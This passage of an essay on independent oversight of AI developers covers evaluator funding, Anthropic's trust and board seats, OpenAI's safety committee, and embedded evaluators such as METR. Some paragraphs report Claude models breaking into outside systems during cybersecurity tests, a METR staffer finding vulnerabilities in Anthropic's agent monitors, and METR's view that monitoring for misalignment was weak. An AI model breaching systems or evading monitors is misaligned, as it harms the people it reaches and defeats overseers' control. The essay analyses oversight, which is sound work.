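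The small size of the AI field is another difficulty. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model and only a handful of companies build one. With three evaluators, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of being assigned the same one the following year. Random assignment would still remove the reward for leniency, because an evaluator's chance of being assigned to a developer again would not depend on what it reported. But it would not stop people in a small field from becoming friends or hoping for jobs at the companies they test.

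The experiment also did little about plants that opted out by filing no audit. Around three in ten did so in a given year under either system, and much of this went unpunished. A regulator with hundreds of factories can still learn a good deal from the rest, but if one of five frontier developers opted out, the regulator might learn nothing about the most capable model.

The Gujarat figures may overstate how much AI evaluators would misreport, because the auditors in the experiment were small private firms. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the large, mostly non-profit institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest plants care more about their reputations and misreport less, although they had no data on this. A well-known AI evaluator may be more like those institutions than like a cut-price audit firm.

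3ie attributes the adoption of the reforms partly to broad agreement, even among industries and auditors, that the existing system was not working.

### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

A credit rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for these grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers (issuers) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the gap between the two dates to isolate the effect of who pays. They compared the ratings both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

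When investors paid S&P, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. Moody's rated the same bonds, so a general change in business conditions cannot easily explain the rise. In the published version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) show that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit.

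Better information could also explain the higher ratings, though they look like a clear case of payment buying leniency. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with agencies that investors paid. Perhaps a borrower shows its accounts more readily to an agency it pays. If so, a fee might also help an AI evaluator see more of a developer's work, which would be an advantage unless the law already guaranteed access.

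Even on the less flattering reading, a fifth of a rating category is a modest bias. How much a bias of that size would matter for AI depends on how close the decision is. If a developer must add safeguards once a model passes a danger threshold, a slightly lenient assessment could change the outcome for a model just above the threshold but not for one far below it. The false readings in Gujarat clustered just inside the legal limit for much the same reason.

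AI evaluators would also have fewer clients than rating agencies. S&P could survive losing one issuer, but an evaluator with five possible clients would have to treat each as a high-fee customer. More evaluators would not necessarily help. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro in which competition between rating agencies makes ratings less informative. If clients can choose their evaluator, each new evaluator gives them another chance at a favourable verdict.

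### Drug company fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new medicine can go on sale. Drug companies have helped pay for its reviews since a 1992 law introduced fees. The companies cannot pick their reviewers or sell a new medicine in the United States without approval, so they lack two of the payer's three powers. In exchange for the fees, they got deadlines for the FDA's decisions. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

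Drug companies' fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. By the 2014 financial year, their share had passed 60%, according to PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. The fees allowed the agency to hire more staff, and faster decisions can get useful medicines to patients sooner.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, examined whether the deadlines made approvals less safe. He counted how many drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2005 later received a severe safety warning or left the market. After corrections, the figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). With counts this small, a few errors could change the comparison. Carpenter had already admitted missing four or five warnings in his original data, though he said that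 the FDA's own records had gaps too.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed a later paper by Carpenter and others. Using what they considered cleaner data and a fuller set of controls, they found that the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his employer had a stake in the answer, but outsiders cannot settle the disagreement just by noting where each researcher worked.

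*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found 21.2 new severe warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs approved before the fee law, and 26.7 per 100 approved after it. But the kinds of drugs companies developed and the FDA's readiness to issue warnings may also have changed over those years.

None of this research shows that the fees made FDA reviewers favour the companies that paid them. It is mostly about deadlines, and its findings are mixed. The more useful lesson for AI is that an industry can bargain over the terms of a compulsory fee. The US fee law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, which gives the companies a regular chance to ask for something in return. AI developers racing one another might value a quick answer even more than drug companies do. A regulator that promised them a decision within 30 days could clear models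 before it had finished testing them.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR is the clearest example of an AI evaluator that takes no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It also receives public money from the UK's AI Security Institute and from the European AI Office, which pays it for technical assistance.

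METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", which means free use of AI companies' models. Developers normally charge for this by the token, a small chunk of text, so a company that withdrew the free tokens would make METR's research more expensive.

METR has no fees to lose, and it has published some unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey of how people used the model had too small a sample and revealed little about the overall level of risk. The evaluator in the invented example would have had $0.8 million at stake when publishing a review like this.

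METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information. The companies had no right to veto the final public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but any of them could withdraw partway through without the public finding out.

METR acknowledges that because it needs good relationships with the companies, it offered them the silent exit and was slow to object when they removed information. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim can be good practice. Still, even without a fee, METR made the kinds of concessions one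 would expect from a paid evaluator worried about renewal.

Donors can also withdraw their funding. People who give because they fear an AI catastrophe might stop giving to an evaluator that kept finding little danger. METR has many donors, so it risks less by disappointing any one of them.

### Five ways to fund an overseer

The table compares five designs by what a single developer could do to its overseer.

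| Design | Choose the overseer? | Cut the money? | Leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable trust funded by one company | Partly, by choosing trustees | Yes, except what it has already paid in | Yes, once its commitments end |
| Unrestricted contributions from all developers | No | Yes, its own share | Yes |
| Compulsory levy | No, unless the industry gets a say in appointments | No | Only by leaving the market |
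| Pooled fund with random assignment | No | Only if payment is voluntary | Only if taking part is voluntary |
| Public budget | No | No, though politicians can | Yes, unless a law requires it to take part |

A single-company trust is only as secure as the money already in it. The company could fix this by fully endowing the trust at the start. At a 4% return, $750 million would produce $30 million a year indefinitely. That is a lot to ask of a company that is unsure whether it wants a board, but a frontier developer could afford it.

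In 2023, Chowdhury proposed funding an overseer through unrestricted contributions from the whole industry. Such funding tempts each company to let the others pay, because every developer, including any that has stopped contributing, benefits if the overseer makes the public more willing to trust AI. If one of five equal contributors leaves, the overseer loses a fifth of its income, and the remaining four must either pay more or accept a weaker overseer.

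A compulsory levy solves this problem by setting the amount in law and making everyone pay. The industry can still lobby as a group for a lower rate or, as with drug fees, for favourable terms.

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) proposes an "industry-supported public interest fund", on the principle that companies whose products cause job losses, psychological harm or violence should help pay to reduce the damage. The author, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, says Meta's funding has not compromised the Board's independence, but wants a wider range of funders to make it sustainable.

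The article compares the proposed fund to the Universal Service Funds that helped expand internet access. US telecoms companies have to pay into those funds, so the comparison suggests a levy, but the proposal does not specify whether AI companies would have to contribute or who would set the amounts. If payment were voluntary, the fund would have the same weakness as Chowdhury's, since a company that disliked a decision could stop paying.

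Random assignment suits evaluators better than it suits a standing board, because an administrator can draw from several evaluators for each job, but there may be only one board. A levy could fund the board, which could then assign evaluators to developers at random and pay them a fixed price. Developers would then be unable to choose their evaluator or withhold its fee. If the law also required them to take part, they could not leave the scheme without giving up the market.

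### The trouble with public money

Funding an overseer from taxes shifts financial influence over it from developers to politicians. Just Security argues for a body independent of both, and cites the US Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of the company's models. Some commentators saw the label as political retaliation.

An overseer that depended on a government for its annual budget might hesitate to clear a company the government disliked, or to block a model the military wanted. Some governments have also restricted speech in the name of protecting the public. Gabon, for example, suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying. An international overseer would also have this funding problem. The IAEA, for example, depends on money from the states it inspects.

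Public inspectors can also be independent of industry and still achieve little. Alongside the audit experiment, Duflo and colleagues arranged extra government inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat, using recently retired staff of the regulator. These plants received 3.14 inspections a year, against 1.39 at the others, and more than twice as many citations for violations, but costly penalties did not rise significantly. In the preliminary results, pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The researchers thought this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a punishment.

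Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must compete with AI developers for staff, because judging the developers' safety arguments requires people who understand the latest research. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", so an evaluator can offer such pay without taking developers' money. But developers can also offer shares that may become very valuable. A government agency tied to ordinary civil service pay would find it even harder to compete.

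A legislature could exempt the overseer from those pay limits and let it collect a levy directly, at a rate fixed in law for many years. Neither a developer nor a minister could then cut its income after an unpopular decision. Less frequent renewals would also give the industry fewer chances to bargain for deadlines, but a badly chosen rate would take longer to correct.

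## Who appoints and removes the overseers: trusts and safety committees at AI companies

An overseer with a secure income can still lose its independence if the company picks its members or can remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to solve this problem internally, using company law. Whoever can elect most of a company's directors can also replace its chief executive, but only if those directors agree.

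In an ordinary company, investors get votes in return for their money, so they appoint and remove the directors, who may feel obliged to put investors' returns first. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the sale of Twitter as an example. He said Elon Musk had offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company.

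OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. This protects directors who turn down profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue on that ground.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

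Anthropic gave much of the power over its board to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special "Class T" share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's outside lawyers, explains that the number of these directors, initially one out of five, was to grow over time.

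By late October 2026 the trust had four members, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who filled one of two vacancies. Shah is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. The article did not list Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who had joined in January.

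Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it said that trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic." Consultation could mean only informing the company of a choice, or it could give the company something close to a veto.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, TheZvi calls the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The current trustees' backgrounds partly support this, since none of the four made a career in AI safety research, unlike the former trustee Paul Christiano. But a trustee's main job is to choose directors, and experience running large institutions is useful for that.

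#### Who fills the seven seats

The flotation changed the trust's position. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held each board seat in early October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed later that month, states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of directors. Boston 25 News explained that this authority is qualified because the trust elects three directors by itself but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to elect a fourth.

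| Who fills the seats | Early October 2026 | Under the flotation papers |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 (one vacant) | 3 |
| The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | 0 | 1 |
| Other shareholders | 3 | 3 |

Anthropic's trustees could advise against releasing a model they all considered dangerous, but managers could release it anyway, because the S-1 denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees could then ask their three directors to call for a vote. The directors would decide for themselves whether to do so, but the trust could replace any who refused.

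Even with three reliable directors, the trust needs a fourth vote. The other shareholders elect three directors, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The result therefore depends on the seventh director, and if that director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trust cannot appoint or remove the seventh director unless the nominating committee agrees, and Boston 25 News reported that the founders are expected to control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, would sit on it under an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rule that such committees be independent.

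The trust may also learn of a release too late to do any of this. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares, but the examples given don't include an ordinary release.

The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is left vacant. Jay Kreps, one of its appointees, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. During those months, its three remaining appointees made up only half of the sitting board, although the trust was entitled to a majority, and the chief executive could break a tie.

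#### The founders' share and the override

The co-founders' power comes from another special share, "Class F", which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters no matter how many shares the company sells. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that a majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes. If they cannot reach a majority, the votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders.

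This is a sensible design if the main danger comes from investors. The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and Anthropic warns buyers that its decisions may reduce the value of their shares. A hostile investor could not take over by outvoting the founders. But if the founders misjudge a risk, or come to care more about staying ahead of OpenAI, only the trust could stop them, and it may not be able to outvote them. Gadinis similarly told Boston 25 News that trustees who disagree with the company would have to remove directors, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

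Shareholders can also override the trust. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The objection was strong at the time, because trustees will hesitate to annoy investors who can easily abolish the trust.

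TheZvi reads the 2026 filing as giving founders and employees, acting together, the power to override the trust. Employees get a third kind of special share, with votes on a few matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Giving founders and employees the override makes a revolt by outside investors less of a threat to the trust, but it also lets the people the trust oversees overrule it.

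The founders' share lapses once most of them have left, and the employees' special shares lapse with it. TheZvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but expects this to happen well after the period in which the company thinks AI will transform the world. If so, the trust will have the most power only after the most dangerous decisions have been made.

#### Is the trust agreement public?

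In early October, the company's trust agreement was not public. Loops pointed out that the company's charter gives shareholders no way to override the trust, so the mechanism for doing so had to be in the trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have required the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. The Oversight Board (2026), by contrast, publishes its trust agreement.

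The S-1 has at least partly changed this by disclosing the classes of share, the founders' votes and the limits on the trust's authority. loops had thought the agreements themselves might be published during the flotation, but it is unclear whether the full trust agreement is now public. A summary in a prospectus is a poor substitute, because the agreement's exact wording decides matters such as how many votes it takes to dissolve the trust, or what happens if the trustees leave their own seats empty.

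The trustees rarely speak in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from them, and Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. An annual commentary gives outsiders some idea of the trustees' views, but the company publishes it, and the trustees, unlike the members of Meta's Oversight Board, have no duty to explain particular decisions.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

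In November 2023 OpenAI's board had most of the formal power an overseer could want. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, its directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff campaigned to bring Sam Altman back after the board dismissed him. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Many of them owned equity in the company, whose value of over $80 billion would have collapsed if they had all left. Altman returned after five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha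 McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed him, left the board.

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman, but they gave way because they could not make employees stay. Nobody overruled them, and a law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that they had acted within their authority, though it also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Part of the failure was avoidable. The directors told the staff little about their reasons, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Even a good explanation might not have been enough, given how much money the staff stood to lose and how easily they could move to Microsoft. An overseer that can delay one release asks much less of employees than one whose only serious power is to dismiss the chief executive.

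Anthropic's investors and customers asked its top lawyer, Brian Israel, whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there, and TIME reports that he told them it could not. He was right in one respect. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. But the directors can still dismiss a chief executive, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

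The money at stake has grown since then. The SEC's *Form 4* (2026) records that on 27 November 2026 Anthropic's chief financial officer used options to buy 830,000 shares for about $1.1 million and sold them for about $75 million. Few employees own that much, but anyone with unsold shares has a reason to side with management against an overseer whose decision would lower the share price.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

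When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of a new public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Despite this minority stake, the foundation kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, to accept the reorganisation. Both offices oversee charities and could have sued to stop it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, obtained similar conditions in a memorandum of understanding.

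One condition requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, under which directors balance the two.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors who review the company's safety practices, remains part of the foundation. It can require OpenAI to add safeguards to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company board's meetings as an observer.

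Formally, the committee can stop a model without replacing anyone, which Anthropic's trust cannot do. But its members are less independent of the company than the trust's are. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and would have helped judge his own company's releases. He left it that September. After the reorganisation, Kolter was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also serve on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two such members.

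This overlap weakens the foundation's power to remove directors, because the people who hold it would mostly be removing themselves. A safety committee member who also serves on the company's board may have approved the budget and launch date of the model under review. The foundation's directors also choose their own successors. Unlike Anthropic's arrangement, OpenAI's gives outside officials a role, since either attorney general could go to court if the foundation broke its commitments.

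No public evidence shows that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee has ever blocked a release. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had dealt with a risk, but he declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Keeping refusals secret spares a company embarrassment, but it gives the public no reason to believe that the overseer ever refuses. In OpenAI's case, outsiders can't tell whether the committee has delayed several models or approved every one.

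### Two advisory boards that collapsed

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and chose all eight members itself. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google abolished the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

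The council had no rules for settling a dispute over a member. Google could keep James and face opposition from its staff, or remove her and show that members served only as long as the company wanted them. Abolishing the council was easier than either option, and because it existed only by Google's decision, nobody could prevent this.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more useful board. In 2019 it accepted the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

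The resignations suggest that an advisory board has some power, because a company that has advertised its ethics board suffers when members resign. But members can resign only once, and afterwards the company has fewer internal critics. Axon's board was most effective when Smith was willing to listen, and it had no binding vote once he had made up his mind.

### Rules of appointment and removal

Board members Yoshino and Lemos listed fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause among their minimum conditions for an AI oversight board. Each rule deals with a different way of pressuring an overseer, and each has a drawback.

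Long terms prevent overseers from softening their decisions as reappointment approaches. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, while members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms. The shorter term matters less because the other trustees vote on who serves next; it would be a serious flaw if the company did. A single long term with no reappointment would remove the problem entirely, but a poor appointee would stay for years.

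Staggered terms stop anyone from replacing a whole board at once. KSL reported that after the founders' share lapses, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. With seven seats, the groups would have two, two and three members, so a buyer who won every seat up for election one year would gain at most three and have to wait another year for a majority. Shareholders who wanted to remove a board that had ignored a danger would face the same delay.

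If an overseer can be removed only for cause, such as taking a bribe or missing meetings, the company cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. Someone other than the company has to decide what counts as cause, or the company can find a cause whenever it wants to remove someone. At Meta, the Oversight Board's trustees decide. The rule does not protect overseers from pressure to resign. OpenAI's investors had no power to remove Toner and McCauley, but both left as part of the deal to end the crisis.

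Letting overseers choose their own successors keeps the company from filling an oversight body with its friends. It can also produce a closed circle of similar people, which FINRA avoids by mixing industry members with members of the public. Self-selection also leaves nobody to step in when members are slow to act. Anthropic's trust left a seat on the company's board empty for months. A deadline would help. For example, a court or another named body could fill any seat the trustees had not filled within 90 days.

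An overseer with no financial stake in a developer may still hope to work there afterwards. Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to own a stake in the company, but that rule would not stop them from joining Anthropic or a competitor after leaving the trust. US law bars senior federal officials from lobbying their former agencies for a year after they leave. A similar ban for AI overseers would probably need to last longer, given what developers can pay. It would also need to cover all frontier developers, since a trustee might otherwise go easy on one company in the hope of being hired by another. Such a ban would deter some of the few people who understand frontier models well enough to oversee them, unless the oversight body paid them while it lasted.

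## What the overseers are allowed to see

Even a board with secure funding and independent members can't judge a model well if the developer decides what evidence the board sees. Suppose a board can block any model that would help someone attack a power grid. The developer sends the board a summary of its tests and a report concluding that the new model could not help with such an attack. If the board can't try the model, read the test records or question the developer's staff, it must either approve the release on trust or block it without evidence.

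A developer's summary can mislead even when nobody intends it to. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

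### Six levels of access

| What the overseer sees | What it can learn | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The developer's own argument | Whatever the developer left out |
| The released model | How the model treats its users | Abilities that filters hide |
| The model before release | Dangers, while there is time to act | Changes made after the test |
| Internal models | How far the developer has really got | What staff use the models for |
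| Logs | What models did in practice | Records that nobody searched |
| Staff | Doubts, and which files to ask for | What staff don't know or won't say |

Access to internal models can change an overseer's conclusions. Judging by Anthropic's released models alone, one could argue in autumn 2026 that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. There were three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

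Access to logs matters because developers can overlook their own incidents. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. The company noticed the omission only while assembling records for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. An outside overseer might prefer that a different company's model do the review.

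An overseer can also test the developer's defences directly. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026

METR's October review dealt with misalignment, the possibility that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

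Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. A low-risk finding based on limited capabilities won't hold for long, because the next model will be more capable.

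METR had far better access for the November assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks it received test scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys and figures on training compute, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff using the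 best internal model said they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

METR had warned of something like this in May, when it complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, compared these findings with Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached it. METR concluded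 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended flotation filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

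McCandlish's argument is a reasonable one for withholding details from the public, but it would be much weaker for withholding them from a board. METR's researchers saw the evidence that the public did not, so a board with the same access could still have made an informed ruling. Courts similarly handle trade secrets by hearing part of a case in private. The public would then have to trust the board's judgement, so the board's independence would matter more. TheZvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic, which could not then simply decline to hand it over.

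### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. OpenAI also committed to embedding evaluators. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

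The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reported that in private negotiations Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights only when working with evaluators new to it. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

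Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

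Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. A company that sets the tiers and decides who moves up can reward an evaluator with access as well as with money.

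The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, noted that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

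The commitments are voluntary, and none of these arrangements stops a developer from ending the access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and that friendships between the two organisations would disqualify many of METR's people under the rules for financial auditors. The essay appeared a month before the October terms, which address publication but do not resolve the objection about revocation.

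Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic can remove its evaluators, with some embarrassment, while a bank cannot remove its examiners. A contract could discourage removal by requiring several months' notice and a published reason, whereas METR allowed a silent exit in its early 2026 pilot.

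### One body with every developer's secrets

Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because METR's staff may also work with competitors. METR's six embedded employees cannot share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have also discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

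These precautions make oversight harder. An employee with doubts about a model will probably say less with a colleague in the room, which may be why METR asked developers in October to allow private interviews. Limiting each evaluator to one company would divide an already small profession, and nobody could tell whether one developer's monitoring was unusually bad.

An oversight board for the whole industry would be an even bigger security problem. A spy who wants the training methods of five frontier developers currently has to break into five companies. If the board kept copies of everything, the spy would only have to break into the board, and a nonprofit or a new agency might well have weaker defences than the companies. Theft could also spread the capabilities the board was meant to control.

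The board could reduce this risk by having its staff read logs and run tests on each developer's own machines, as six METR staff do at Anthropic, and take away only their conclusions. But the developer could then see which files they opened and might guess what they suspected. To investigate a developer's honesty, the board would therefore need copies of at least some records.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

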